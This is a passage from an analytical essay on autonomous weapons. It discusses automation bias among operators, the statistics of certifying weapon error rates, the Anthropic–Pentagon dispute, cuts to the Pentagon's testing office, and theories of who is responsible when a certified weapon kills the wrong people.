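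How much this matters depends on the length of the gap. Not much will usually change in five seconds. But if a drone with the same software searched for a new vehicle after losing the first one, it would be choosing the target itself, and the pilot's earlier click would be a poor substitute for judging the new vehicle. The Ukrainian experience shows why militaries want this kind of autonomy, but not yet how often these drones hit something the pilot did not choose, because neither army publishes figures.

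### Can better conditions restore control?

People who favour human control over each attack can reply that crews fail because militaries give them bad screens, too little time and too many targets, so militaries should improve those conditions rather than remove the person. Some of these remedies have evidence to support them, but it is limited.

*AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, compares the design philosophies of Airbus and Boeing cockpits and finds that interfaces contribute to automation bias even among highly trained pilots. It finds no single approach that always works. The researchers who studied pilots in icing conditions recommended displays that show what is happening without advising what to do, unless the advice is perfectly reliable. Cummings and Guerlain took a similar approach when they dropped the ranking, but they had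 not yet tested whether operators did better without it.

Explanations are a more popular remedy, and Amoroso and Tamburrini want operators to see why a machine proposes an attack. The Israeli experiments suggest that this changes behaviour, because more detail made participants as willing to act on the system's information as on an officer's. That is an improvement only if the system is right, since a convincing explanation of a wrong target would presumably raise approvals too. The National Intelligence University (2023) reports that experienced professionals were more accurate when they worked with AI agents that explained more. But Kahn and colleagues cite research in which explanations that were too simple or too demanding made misplaced trust more likely. According to the same research, the designs that work best get people to check the machine's output themselves. For a strike, the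 analyst might have to look at the original images before seeing the system's conclusion.

Human control takes time. Horowitz and Kahn found that people changed their answers about three percentage points more often in the harder rounds, but those rounds combined shorter deadlines with better-hidden aircraft, so the effect of time alone is unclear. Control of the Patriot became slower after the F-18 was lost, when the Air Force stopped units from firing without its specific permission. No more friendly aircraft were shot down in that campaign, but no more Patriots were launched either. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for such a procedure, and Hawley says it was lucky that Iraq fired no more of them.

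Training seems to help, but it is unclear what kind. The cadets at West Point, who take courses on AI and military decision-making, followed bad advice less than half as often as civilians. But they had also chosen a military career and were far better at recognising the aircraft in practice. When Kahn and colleagues controlled for practice scores and background in AI, the difference between the groups remained, but neither factor predicted who would follow bad advice. The courses may or may not have made the cadets more careful. If Horowitz and Kahn are right that people with a moderate background in AI defer to it most, a short introductory course could even make people defer to it more.

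The Army changed Patriot training after 2003. Crews now practise situations like the ones that went wrong, and instructors teach them to question the system's classifications. Hawley thinks this is an improvement, but he says the courses did not get much longer and soldiers still move to other jobs before they become expert at this one. When tests depart from the script, crews still make the same sort of mistake. He points to air traffic control, nuclear submarines and aircraft carriers as evidence that people can manage dangerous technology reliably for years. They do it by staying constantly suspicious of their own operations, and some have had to build a separate culture that puts them at odds with the rest of their organisation.

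Operators may also lose the skills they need to intervene over time, because someone whose only job is to step in when the machine fails gets very little practice. A one-day experiment would not detect this loss. The Australian Army Research Centre describes the fear of "moral deskilling", in which soldiers who leave ethical decisions to software gradually lose the ability to make them. Hawley reports a similar loss of practical skills among pilots who rely too much on automated flight controls.

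Giving each person fewer targets is the remedy with the least direct evidence, since none of these experiments varied the number of targets per participant. It is also the remedy militaries are least likely to adopt, because they buy the software largely to do more targeting with fewer people. Shereshevsky and Shany suggest using law to reduce the number of targets. A rule could presume that an AI-assisted strike is illegal if the expected civilian harm exceeds a fixed numerical limit, or permit such strikes only against high-value targets. Shereshevsky concedes that states would struggle to define a high-value target, and that the rule might encourage defenders to hide among civilians.

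Whether these remedies can work depends on which side controls how much time there is to decide. A ship's crew has only seconds to respond to an incoming missile, and no regulation can give it more. A second article in War on the Rocks argues that in such cases a person in the loop can make things worse, and that insisting on one can distract from better solutions. Hawley agrees that a mass missile attack would overwhelm operators who tried to approve every shot. For such defences Cummings has the stronger argument, and her opponents have partly conceded it. Amoroso and Tamburrini would let a machine fire on incoming missiles with a person only supervising.

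When the target is a building, or a man asleep at home, the attacker usually sets the pace. A commander can order analysts to spend an hour on each target and accept fewer strikes. Limiting them to 20 seconds would be the commander's choice, so the failures of Patriot crews are weak evidence about whether people could control attacks of this kind. Cummings relies on the same analysts to certify targets. Both sides therefore need the people who approve the target list to have enough time to disagree with it, whichever side is right about the operator's last few seconds.

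## Whether a weapon can be shown to outperform people

If people often fail under pressure, a weapon can improve on them without being perfect. Cummings asks only for proof that it does significantly better than people would in similar circumstances, so her scheme depends on whether anyone can supply that proof.

A certifier has to know how often the weapon attacks the wrong thing, how often it fails to detect a target it should have hit, and how often people make the same errors doing the same job in similar conditions. The trials also have to resemble the battlefield, because a weapon that does well on a test range may do badly elsewhere.

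### How many trials are enough

Completing 100 trials without a mistake is weak evidence that a weapon is reliable, because a weapon that fails on average once in 1,000 attempts would do the same about nine times out of ten.

If the true failure rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of *n* clean trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Statisticians often use the 95 per cent upper bound on *p*, which is the failure rate at which a clean run would have a 5 per cent chance of happening. When *p* is small, this bound is about 3/*n*. So 300 clean trials support a claim of fewer than 1 failure in 100. A claim of fewer than 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 clean trials, and 1 in 10,000 about 30,000.

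If the weapon fails once in testing, the bound rises to about 4.7/*n*, and the certifier needs some 4,700 trials to claim a failure rate below 1 in 1,000. Even a weapon with a true failure rate of 1 in 10,000 has about a one-in-four chance of failing at least once in 3,000 trials.

Firing 3,000 Tomahawks at $1 million each would cost $3 billion. Testers can avoid most of this expense by flying the sensor past targets without launching a missile, or by running simulations, though a simulation's usefulness depends on how closely it resembles real terrain and sensors.

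Making the trials independent is harder. Testers who fly 3,000 passes over the same tank in the same field on the same afternoon learn little more than they would from a few passes. Errors may not be independent in use either. Fifty drones running the same software may all make the same mistake in the same situation, whereas fifty pilots will mostly make different mistakes at different times. A weapon with a low average error rate could therefore still make many errors in a single night.

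### Few targets among many objects

A commander cannot work out from the failure rate alone how many of the weapon's attacks will be wrong, because that also depends on what else is in the area.

Suppose a weapon searches an area with 1,000 objects, of which 10 are lawful targets. It finds 95 per cent of the targets and wrongly flags only 1 per cent of everything else, which sounds impressive. On average it will make 9.5 correct engagements. But 1 per cent of the other 990 objects is 9.9, so slightly more than half of its attacks will be wrong. The same weapon does far better or far worse elsewhere:

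| Setting | Objects | Lawful targets | Correct engagements | Wrong engagements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enemy base in open country | 100 | 50 | 47.5 | 0.5 |
| Road with mixed traffic | 1,000 | 10 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| City | 100,000 | 10 | 9.5 | about 1,000 |

To make ten correct engagements for each wrong one on the road, the weapon could wrongly flag only about 1 in 1,000 civilian objects as targets. Showing that would take roughly 3,000 trials without an error on civilian objects alone. A drone that circles for nine hours also scans the same lorry many times and could misidentify it each time.

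Designers can reduce wrong attacks by raising the software's confidence threshold for flagging a target. It might then find only 80 per cent of the targets but wrongly flag only 0.1 per cent of other objects, which on the road means 8 correct engagements and 1 wrong one. A commander who wants more hits could lower the threshold again. A certificate therefore has to specify the threshold as well as the weapon, particularly if Israeli commanders in Gaza did choose how much confidence was enough.

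The example also shows a weakness in using people as the standard. Suppose a human crew on the same road would find 90 per cent of the targets and wrongly flag 2 per cent of other objects. The crew would make 9 correct attacks and about 20 wrong ones. The weapon beats the crew on both measures, so it could pass Cummings's test, but most of its attacks would still hit the wrong objects. Preventing this would require refusing to approve the mission at her strategic layer.

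### Conditions that the trials leave out

Suppose that only 60 of the 3,000 clean trials took place in fog. The bound is 1 in 1,000 for all the trials together, but for fog alone it is 3/60, or 1 in 20. If the next campaign takes place in a foggy valley, the trials support a claim fifty times weaker than the one on the certificate.

The certifier could also run 3,000 trials each in fog, in snow, in smoke and at dusk, and more with mud on the lens, but the combinations of these conditions multiply quickly. Cummings wrote in Technology and Society that engineers could not predict when a vision system would misidentify something, so they cannot easily tell which combinations they can skip. According to the ICRC, the draft that the GGE discussed in August 2026 calls for testing in "realistic and variable operational environments" and for weapons whose identification of targets is adequately predictable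 and reliable. Someone would still have to decide what numerical threshold counts as adequate.

An enemy makes this much worse, because the arithmetic of failure-free trials holds only if situations turn up more or less at random, and an enemy will look for the weapon's weaknesses. If a certain pattern of paint makes the software fail, and that pattern turns up on one in 10,000 vehicles, the failure is rare until the enemy discovers it and paints every vehicle that way. An enemy who recovers an unexploded drone can test it to find such patterns.

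Some deception mainly wastes ammunition, as when a drone attacks an inflatable tank like those armies built in the Second World War. It is more serious if an enemy can make a bus resemble a troop carrier, perhaps to provoke an atrocity and film it. Software that relies on an incidental feature, like the classifier that recognised wolves by the snow around them, would be easy to fool. The Pentagon's rules call for trials against opponents who adapt. Such trials can reveal weaknesses, but they cannot measure the failure rate for tricks the testers did not think of.

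### Updates and weapons that interact

Even a good result may not stay valid for long. *Software-Defined Defence* (Sofia, Mendez and colleagues, 2026) describes a "lifecycle paradox" in which militaries buy hardware over decades, but the software needs patches every few weeks or months and the AI models may need updates within hours. Its example is Ukraine, where the ability to revise software quickly can affect battlefield results within months.

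When engineers retrain a neural network to recognise a new kind of launcher, it may start to misclassify lorries it previously got right. Strictly, the earlier trials tested a different weapon. A military that updated its drones every week and repeated 3,000 trials each time would need to run more than 400 a day. It could instead replay recorded sensor data overnight, which would catch many old mistakes that had come back but few new ones.

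Sofia and colleagues at fortiss, a research institute in Munich, want *incremental certification*, in which assessors re-examine only what an update affects. Under their timetable, researchers would demonstrate it between 2027 and 2029 and validate the whole process under realistic conditions by 2030. Incremental certification may suit conventional software, where engineers can often say which parts a change touches. It is harder with a neural network, because retraining can change its behaviour almost anywhere.

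Weapons also affect one another. Twenty different systems form 190 pairs, any of which might interact badly, not counting groups of three or more. The Patriot shot down the F-18 in 2003 only because several things went wrong at once, and testing any one of them alone would probably have missed the danger. Testers also cannot run trials against the enemy's autonomous weapons, which their own weapons will face in combat.

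### How often people get it wrong

Human performance may be even harder to measure. One inquiry counted 130 errors behind the Black Hawk shootdown, but calculating an error rate would also require knowing how many times F-15 pilots met an unidentified helicopter and responded correctly, including the times they held their fire. Militaries seldom collect such figures, and they have reasons not to publish them.

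The experiments on automated advice do not show how well a trained crew would perform in combat, because the participants were civilians and cadets who identified aircraft on a screen and were not under fire.

The best available method is probably to give soldiers and the weapon the same trials, with the same view and time limit, and compare their answers. Even then, the human error rate will be uncertain. If trained crews make 5 mistakes in 500 trials, the best estimate is 1 per cent, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.3 to 2.3 per cent. A cautious certifier would compare the weapon with the lower figure. Showing that the weapon errs less often than that would take more than 900 trials without a mistake, whereas 300 would be enough for a rate of 1 per cent.

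The certifier also has to decide which people to compare the weapon with. A rested crew with a good screen will do better than an exhausted one under fire, so a manufacturer could make its weapon look good by comparing it with the exhausted crew. A fairer comparison would be with a person who uses the same recognition software and makes the final decision. If people and machines tend to make different mistakes, as Amoroso and Tamburrini argue, the pair could do better than either alone, so outperforming an unaided pilot would not show that the weapon outperforms the pair.

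### Aircraft and driverless cars

Airliners are often cited as an example of successful certification. American and European regulators want any failure that would destroy the aircraft to be "extremely improbable", which they interpret as about once in a billion flight hours. By the same arithmetic as above, showing this through testing alone would take 3 billion hours without such a failure, or more than 800 years for a thousand airliners flying ten hours a day.

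Regulators therefore rely mostly on analysis. Manufacturers show that several independent parts would have to fail together to cause a crash, and they trace each software requirement through to the code and the tests. Investigators study crashes and publish what they find, and regulators can ground every aircraft of a type. A missile that matches stored images by fixed rules could go through a similar process. The process suits a neural network badly, because its developers did not write a rule for recognising a tank and cannot locate one in the network.

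Driverless cars are a closer comparison, since they also depend on learned vision. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to safety*, asked how far such cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. American drivers were causing about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95 per cent confidence that it matched that rate, according to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, a fleet would have to cover 275 million miles without a death (3 divided by the human rate). A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about twelve and a half years. The task looked close to hopeless, because no developer had then logged more than about 1.3 million autonomous miles.

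By the end of June 2026, Waymo's taxis had driven more than 270 million miles without a human driver in five American metropolitan areas. The company reports 82 per cent fewer crashes that caused an injury than human drivers would have had, and 95 per cent fewer that caused a serious injury or worse. The reduction in serious crashes is 55, which implies that Waymo had about 3 where human drivers would have had about 58. A count of 3 could plausibly come from an average as high as about 8, which is still far below 58, so the difference is very unlikely to be chance. Deaths are rarer than serious injuries, so the data provide less evidence about them.

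Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) reports that an independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety was also favourable. The study compared about 50 million Waymo miles with about 222 billion miles driven by people in the same places and years. Waymo had 68 per cent fewer crashes of the kind that people must report to the police. But in Austin, one of the four cities, Waymo's crash rate was higher than that of human drivers, so a certificate based on the average would have been wrong about that city.

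Cummings doubted in 2019 that engineers could establish whether an autonomous system does better than people at a complex, dangerous task. They have since done so for driving in certain cities, by putting self-driving cars on real roads, with a duty to report crashes to federal safety authorities, and comparing the results with a huge record of human driving. None of these conditions exists for weapons. A military could gather hundreds of millions of comparable observations only by fighting a very long war, and the early mistakes would kill people who had not agreed to take part in a trial.

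### What target recognition can do now

Cummings's description of computer vision is out of date. She wrote that driverless cars, like all systems that use computer vision, were "deeply flawed in their ability to reliably identify objects". By March 2026, according to Quartz (2026), Waymo's cars had 93 per cent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than human drivers on comparable roads. That would be very unlikely if the cars often failed to detect people. However, Quartz also reports that they drive only on city roads that Waymo has mapped beforehand.

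Doubt is harder to handle when recognising a target than when driving. A car that is unsure whether a shape is a child or a bin can brake for both, and a needless stop delays its passengers by a few seconds. A weapon that treats every doubtful shape as a target will kill civilians. If it leaves every doubtful shape alone, it will be safer but may be of little use against an enemy who hides. The weapon also has to work out whether a person is a soldier, a medic or someone trying to surrender, while the car only has to notice a pedestrian.

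Military systems have improved too. Sofia and colleagues associate AI navigation in drones with substantially better mission performance. But the drones in Ukraine that finish an attack after losing their radio link are mostly following a vehicle that a pilot has already chosen. Their success is evidence of good tracking, but much weaker evidence that the software could have found the right vehicle by itself. An anti-radar drone has an even easier task because military radars emit distinctive signals, though it can't tell from those signals who is standing nearby.

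No military seems to have published an error rate for a weapon that finds moving vehicles among civilian traffic, let alone one for people doing the same task in the same conditions. It is therefore unclear how well the best systems of 2026 would cope with damaged vehicles, launchers half covered by a tarpaulin, or enemy decoys. They are surely much better than the systems Cummings described, but nobody outside the armed forces yet knows whether they are better than soldiers, and the armed forces may not know either.

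### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

In 2026 the AI company Anthropic argued that Claude, its large language model, was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic supplies Claude to the Pentagon under terms that forbid its use for that purpose and for mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked the company to drop its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept those two.

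Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) that autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense", but objected that frontier (most advanced) AI systems were "simply not reliable enough" to power them and that proper guardrails did not yet exist. He said Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon on making these systems more reliable, but that the Pentagon had not accepted. In emails quoted in *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), he based the two restrictions on how the models behave, including their "edge cases, and failure modes", and said he was not second-guessing the military's expertise.

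Amodei's position is close to Cummings's, because both allow that better technology could change the answer. His statement is more credible because it goes against his company's commercial interest. But he gives no error rate for Claude or for soldiers. His statement also concerns large general-purpose models, which may fail quite differently from a small program built to recognise one type of tank. He made it in February 2026, so it may not hold for later models.

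The Pentagon answered with an argument about authority. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), the Pentagon's spokesman said it had no interest in deploying autonomous weapons but wanted to use AI for "all lawful purposes". The Pentagon's technology chief said that Google, OpenAI and xAI had accepted its terms, SecurityWeek reports. At a meeting in February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that other suppliers had never raised them. That does not show that the other suppliers' models are more reliable, because those companies may have tested for different things or been content to leave the question of reliability to the Pentagon.

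Three days later the government began to blacklist the company as a "supply chain risk", a label that bars the military and its contractors from using Claude. In August the district court ruled that most of these measures were unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism. On 25 September a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold a designation made under a different law. Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, quotes the majority's view that the president and the secretary must decide "how best to balance the competing risks". Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October. In late November Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought the full court would probably grant one.

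Neither court had to determine whether Claude could identify a target as well as a soldier can, because the judges were deciding whether the government had acted lawfully. Anthropic doubted that Claude could do the job, and the government said the law was what counted. Cummings's scheme needs an independent body to run the trials and publish the results.

### The Pentagon's test office

In the United States, the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation looks suited to the job. Congress created it in 1983 after scandals over weapons such as the M16 rifle, which had malfunctioned in Vietnam. The armed services run most of their own trials, but the office oversees those trials and reports independently to the defense secretary and Congress on whether each weapon works.

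In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's testing office to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader (Military Times, *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader*, 2025). He said this would remove redundant work and help the military field its best systems faster. The office had 126 authorised civilian posts before the cut and was back up to 45 by January 2026, according to *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) by the GAO, Congress's auditors, and Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). The number of programmes it oversees fell from 265 to 173 in a year, partly because some had finished testing or ended.

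Several of the losses matter especially for autonomous weapons. The reorganisation abolished the unit that handled emerging technologies. The remaining staff told GAO they had too little expertise in electronic warfare, which includes the jamming and deception that an autonomous weapon would face. In February 2026 the office was overseeing only 15 of roughly 110 programmes on a fast track that skips some of the usual steps, and staff feared that the services might use this route to avoid realistic testing. GAO found a greater risk that weapons would reach troops with undocumented faults, but it did not identify any case in which this had happened.

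Outsiders can also see fewer of the results. By 31 July 2026 the office had removed all its unclassified annual reports from its website, according to a letter from members of Congress published by the Office of Senator Warren (2026). Terrill (2026), in *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*, reports the Pentagon's view that the cuts to the office will save money, and critics' warnings of costly mistakes. Hegseth has said, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." There are good military reasons to hurry, but a certifier needs time, specialists and data, and the office now has less of each. Other countries could set up better institutions, but the American military is the most likely to need certificates at scale, and it is becoming less able to issue them.

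### Narrow certificates

Supporters of certification can answer much of this by requiring proof that a weapon outperforms people under specified conditions rather than everywhere. A certificate could name the target, the place, the season, the software version and the longest permitted search, and expire when any of these changed.

An authority might certify the radar-hunting drone only against one type of naval radar, far out at sea, in moderate weather, for searches of up to an hour. The certifier would have far fewer conditions to cover, so a few thousand varied trials might be enough. The base rate would also help, because most of what the drone met would be either a warship or empty water. The ICRC uses similar reasoning to justify limiting targets to military objectives by nature. Waymo has shown that its cars are safer than people in particular cities, which supports this approach,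 and the Austin result is a good reason to certify one place at a time.

Monitoring would continue after the military fielded the weapon. Suppose the weapon is certified to make no more than 1 wrong attack in 1,000, and the first 500 attacks include 3 wrong ones. If its true error rate were within that limit, the chance of 3 or more wrong attacks would be at most about 1.4 per cent, so the authority should suspend the certificate and investigate the errors. The rule is simple enough to write before anyone has a reason to dispute it.

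A monitored certificate works only if people find out what the weapon hit. A car crash leaves witnesses and an insurance claim, but a mistaken strike behind enemy lines may go unreported, which would make the weapon look better than it is. The developer may not see the results either. Anthropic, for example, cannot directly see how the Pentagon uses its model, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California. For the certificate to mean much, the military would have to inspect a sample of strikes and share its findings with the developer and the certifier.

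Narrow certificates also do not cover much of what militaries want. Cummings herself wrote that only a small percentage of targets are static, well mapped and within the rules of engagement. The launchers on 20 miles of road are outside that group, and a certificate for the open sea does not help the commander who has to find them.

That commander will be tempted to use the weapon in conditions its certificate does not cover, much as Patriot crews in 1991 switched to the automatic mode that the Army had told them not to use. Engineers can prevent some of this by building a weapon that will not search outside a mapped area or after a set hour, but someone still has to check on the day that no fishing boat has sailed into the area.

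## Accountability, dignity and whether fewer errors are enough

Many critics predict that autonomous weapons will make terrible mistakes. According to Cook's *Taming Killer Robots* (2019), Human Rights Watch argued that such a weapon could not tell a fighter out of uniform from a civilian, partly because judging what people intend can require reading their emotions. Good enough test results would answer that objection.

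Suppose the radar-hunting drone has been certified only for the open sea, and that it attacks the wrong vessel less often than a trained crew would. It then sinks a fishing boat and kills six people. Some critics would still object to the weapon, either because nobody can fairly be held responsible for the deaths or because a machine should not have made the decision at all.

### Sparrow's responsibility gap

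The philosopher Robert Sparrow made the best-known version of the first objection in *Killer Robots* (2007). He imagines an aircraft, directed by a sophisticated AI, that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. Nothing has malfunctioned. The machine may have calculated that guarding prisoners would cost too much. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge, and Sparrow asks who should face one here. His argument runs roughly as follows:

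1. A way of fighting is just only if someone can fairly be held responsible for the deaths it causes.
2. The programmers are not responsible for what a sufficiently autonomous weapon chooses to do.
3. The commander who sent it is not responsible either.
4. The machine cannot be responsible.
5. There is nobody else to hold responsible.
6. It is therefore wrong to use such weapons.

Sparrow leaves the fifth step unstated. He also reserves "autonomous" for a machine that acts on something like its own beliefs and values and revises them through experience. He thought the weapons of 2007, including a cruise missile that could choose a target on arrival, raised no new ethical question. He would probably treat the sinking of the fishing boat like a stray artillery shell and hold the commander responsible. The argument therefore applies more to future weapons than to the drone.

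Sparrow defends the first premise by appealing to respect. He says that we treat our enemies like vermin if nobody answers for killing them, and that their relatives are entitled to know who killed them and why. He accepts that accidents sometimes leave nobody to blame, and objects only to weapons that typically leave nobody to blame. That concession helps the case for certified weapons, because their wrongful killings should be rare.

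In *Just War and Robots' Killings* (2016), Simpson and Müller reject the premise more directly by comparing a weapon to a bridge. A regulator sets the loads and weather the bridge must withstand, engineers build it to that standard, and drivers obey the weight limit. If it collapses because one of them failed to do their part, that person is to blame. But if a once-in-300-years flood sweeps it away, perhaps nobody is to blame, because a stronger bridge would have used money needed elsewhere. By the same reasoning, a robot that attacked one non-combatant for every 100 combatants might be permissible, and nobody would be to blame for those deaths. Simpson and Müller add that a product's maker might still owe compensation for harm that was nobody's fault. The families of the fishing crew could therefore receive money and an explanation even if no one deserved punishment.

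The second premise is weak. Sparrow says programmers who disclose a weapon's limits pass responsibility to the buyer, but that means someone is still responsible. He also compares the programmers of a learning machine to parents, who are no longer responsible for children who have left home. But engineers decide whether a weapon keeps learning after it leaves the factory. The philosopher Seumas Miller (2025) points out that they can stop it from learning during a mission. If they let it continue, they can be held responsible for that choice.

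Sparrow supports the third premise with a comparison to child soldiers, who are too independent for their commanders to control fully but too immature to be blamed. Simpson and Müller reply that Joseph Kony, the leader of the Lord's Resistance Army in central Africa, and his lieutenants are undoubtedly responsible for killings by the group's child soldiers. Someone who hands a learner driver the keys and walks away is likewise responsible for the crash.

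This reply works well against a commander who launches an unreliable weapon, but less well if the weapon is reliable, because relying on something that makes fewer mistakes than people is hardly negligent. Success in testing would therefore make it harder to blame the commander for the mistakes that remain.

Few people dispute the fourth premise. With it, Sparrow has ruled out programmers, commanders and machines. *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots*, published in The Gradient, an online magazine about AI, calls the whole argument the "no appropriate subject of punishment" objection. Sparrow argues that punishment requires a culprit who can suffer in a way that moves us. Switching off the drone would therefore not punish anyone, though it might prevent another sinking. A machine that could suffer in that way would be a moral person, and sending it to war would be no better than sending a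 soldier.

Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, suggest that a person of sufficiently high standing could fill the gap by signing a "blank check", accepting responsibility in advance for whatever the machines do. This partly answers Sparrow's worry that it would be unfair to punish a commander for something beyond their control. But agreeing to take the blame does not make someone blameworthy, and the victims' families gain little if the general who signed faces no real penalty.

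Requiring a person to approve each attack would not completely remove the problem either. Sparrow describes a fighter pilot whose computer turns radar data into icons marked as friend or foe. If an icon is wrong, the pilot bases the final decision on an earlier, mistaken decision by the machine.

### Commanders

In *Command Responsibility* (2021), Matthew Miller, a US Army lawyer, thinks existing law provides most of the answer. He starts from the rule that commanders are criminally liable for their forces' crimes if they knew or should have known about them and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent, report or punish them. Commanders must also seek information that is reasonably available. The rule applies all the way up the chain of command.

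Miller would define meaningful human control as whatever control a commander needs to meet this duty. At a minimum, commanders must understand what the weapon can do, limit where and when it operates, and be able to investigate when it does something unexpected. He gives the example of a tank-hunting weapon that mistakes civilian vehicles for tanks slightly more often than a person would. The commander could confine it to stretches of road far from towns, use it when there is little traffic and set up roadblocks. A commander who used it near a town without such precautions could face prosecution.

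The commander of the certified drone, however, took the precautions. Miller accepts that nobody commits a crime if a weapon does something unforeseeable, just as nobody does when a satellite-guided bomb's guidance fails. But the commander must then report the incident, and someone must investigate what went wrong. Continuing to use the weapon without taking these steps could itself be a crime. If investigators cannot work out why the AI acted as it did, Miller thinks commanders will have to restrict the weapon severely or stop using it.

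Miller says this defence works only the first time, because after that the failure is foreseeable. That is reasonable for a bomb with one faulty part, but a neural network may misread a fishing boat in fog and later a ferry at dusk, and each failure will be new. A commander given a certificate that allows one wrong attack in 1,000 also knows that mistakes will happen, but not when. Launching the weapon anyway looks more like accepting a known risk than committing a crime, and the certificate would be good evidence that the risk was reasonable.

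The doctrine of command responsibility makes commanders answer for crimes by their subordinates, but a machine cannot commit a crime because, as Seumas Miller points out, criminal guilt requires intentions, which machines do not have. A court could extend the doctrine to machines, or try the commander for their own conduct, but it would still need to find that the commander had done something wrong.

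### Responsibility shared by a group

Seumas Miller challenges Sparrow's unstated assumption that responsibility must fall on a programmer, a commander or a machine. His example is a drone strike on a man burying a bomb. A soldier on the ground reports the man, analysts study the video, a commander gives the order and an operator fires. Each is responsible for their own part, and all are jointly responsible for the death because they acted together towards a shared end.

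He thinks institutions can close many responsibility gaps by redesigning people's jobs. A military could make checking a weapon's identification of targets part of a particular job, and then hold whoever has that job to account. If a unit's joint failure led to a very bad result, a court might hold the whole unit criminally liable, including people who only failed to report what others were doing. Commanders would face heavier penalties than their subordinates.

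This is a promising way to deal with deaths caused by many small failures, as in the Black Hawk shootdown, and it gives people a reason to report problems early. But it fits people who design weapons less well than people who carry out a strike. An engineer who chose training images five years earlier knew nothing about this mission and may not have shared its aim. Miller includes designers who knew of the danger, but not those whose ordinary work turned out badly. Punishing an entire unit also risks punishing people who could not have prevented the deaths.

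He does not offer this as a defence of weapons that operate without supervision, which he would prohibit. He would accept a weapon that attacks by itself only if a person can override it and other strict conditions hold. One case he considers is a mass attack by enemy aircraft, in which a person could stop the defence as a whole but could not judge each shot.

### Manufacturers and the contractor defence

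Cummings, in Technology and Society, proposes ending the indemnity American manufacturers have for battlefield accidents. An indemnity is usually a promise to cover someone's losses. Manufacturers can also rely on the government contractor defence, which can defeat a lawsuit altogether.

The defence comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Boyle v. United Technologies Corp* (1988). A Marine helicopter crashed during training and its pilot drowned. His father sued the manufacturer, arguing that the escape hatch should have opened inwards, but the government's contract required one that opened outwards. The Court reasoned that since nobody can sue the government for choosing a design, letting people sue the company for following that choice would undermine the government's protection.

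A manufacturer can use the defence if it meets three conditions:

- The government approved precise specifications.
- The equipment conformed to them.
- The supplier warned the government about the dangers they involved.

In *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court narrowed the argument for contractors' immunity. A former soldier had sued a company that employed a Taliban suicide bomber at an American base in Afghanistan. The bomber killed five people in 2016, and the Army blamed the company's poor supervision. Lower courts dismissed the case because it arose from combat. In April the justices ruled six to three that it could go ahead, because the government had neither ordered nor authorised what the company did. According to Bloomberg Law's *Battlefield Contractors Confront Risks After High Court Ruling* (2026), plaintiffs may now proceed by showing that what the contractor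 did differed from what the government wanted.

How this would apply to a certified drone depends on what the government specified. *Boyle* gives the example of a government contract that sets an air conditioner's cooling capacity but not how it is built. The manufacturer can still be sued for leaving out a safety feature, because the contract didn't prevent it from adding one. If the Pentagon asked only for a drone with fewer than one wrong attack in 1,000, and left the training data to the company, a lawsuit over poor training data might be allowed to proceed.

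If officials had examined and approved the data, the design and the known weaknesses, the manufacturer would probably be protected. More thorough government certification would therefore strengthen the manufacturer's defence, which is a problem for Cummings. Her reform would have to change contractor liability law as well as add tests.

Even then, the families of the fishing crew might get nothing. *Hencely* concerned a soldier injured on his own base by a company's lax supervision. A strike is normally the military's own decision, and courts could still block lawsuits that challenge such decisions under the ruling. The government also remains immune from claims arising from wartime combat. The three dissenting justices thought that even Hencely's lawsuit would interfere with the conduct of war. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Says Negligence Suits Against Military Contractor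 ... Are Not Preempted* (2026) notes that Congress could restore broad protection or remove it.

### Who would answer for the fishing boat

The answer depends on what went wrong, as this table sets out for the American case.

| What went wrong | Who could answer | The main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| The manufacturer hid a weakness or departed from the specification | The manufacturer, in a civil lawsuit | The evidence may be secret, and a court may treat the strike as a military decision |
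| The manufacturer built what the government approved and gave proper warnings | The officials who approved it | *Boyle* protects the company, and the government has its own immunity |
| Testers passed a drone that had not met the standard | The testers and their superiors | The military would mostly be investigating itself |
| An official approved an area known to be full of fishing boats | The official, perhaps in a criminal court | Prosecutors must show what the official knew or should have known |
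| The commander launched the drone outside its certified limits | The commander | The same |
| A supervisor had time to stop the attack and did not | The supervisor | The military may blame operators for errors they could not prevent |
| Everyone did their job and the drone still failed | Nobody is to blame, but the state could pay compensation | Existing law does not clearly oblige it to |

In most of these cases there is someone to hold responsible, but in practice outsiders may never find out which case applies. The silence after the Minab school strike, in which two ordinary cruise missiles hit their assigned coordinates, shows that this problem can arise without autonomous weapons.

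The last row is the real gap, and it would become more common as weapons improved, because carelessness would explain fewer of the remaining mistakes. Simpson and Müller describe a legal standard that would help, under which someone is liable for every failure whether or not they were at fault. A state could adopt this for certified weapons and pay victims automatically. Manufacturers could share the cost, though they would presumably charge more for the weapons. Such compensation would not satisfy Sparrow, who wants a person to answer for the decision to kill, but it would give the military a financial reason to count its mistakes.

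### Being killed by a machine's decision

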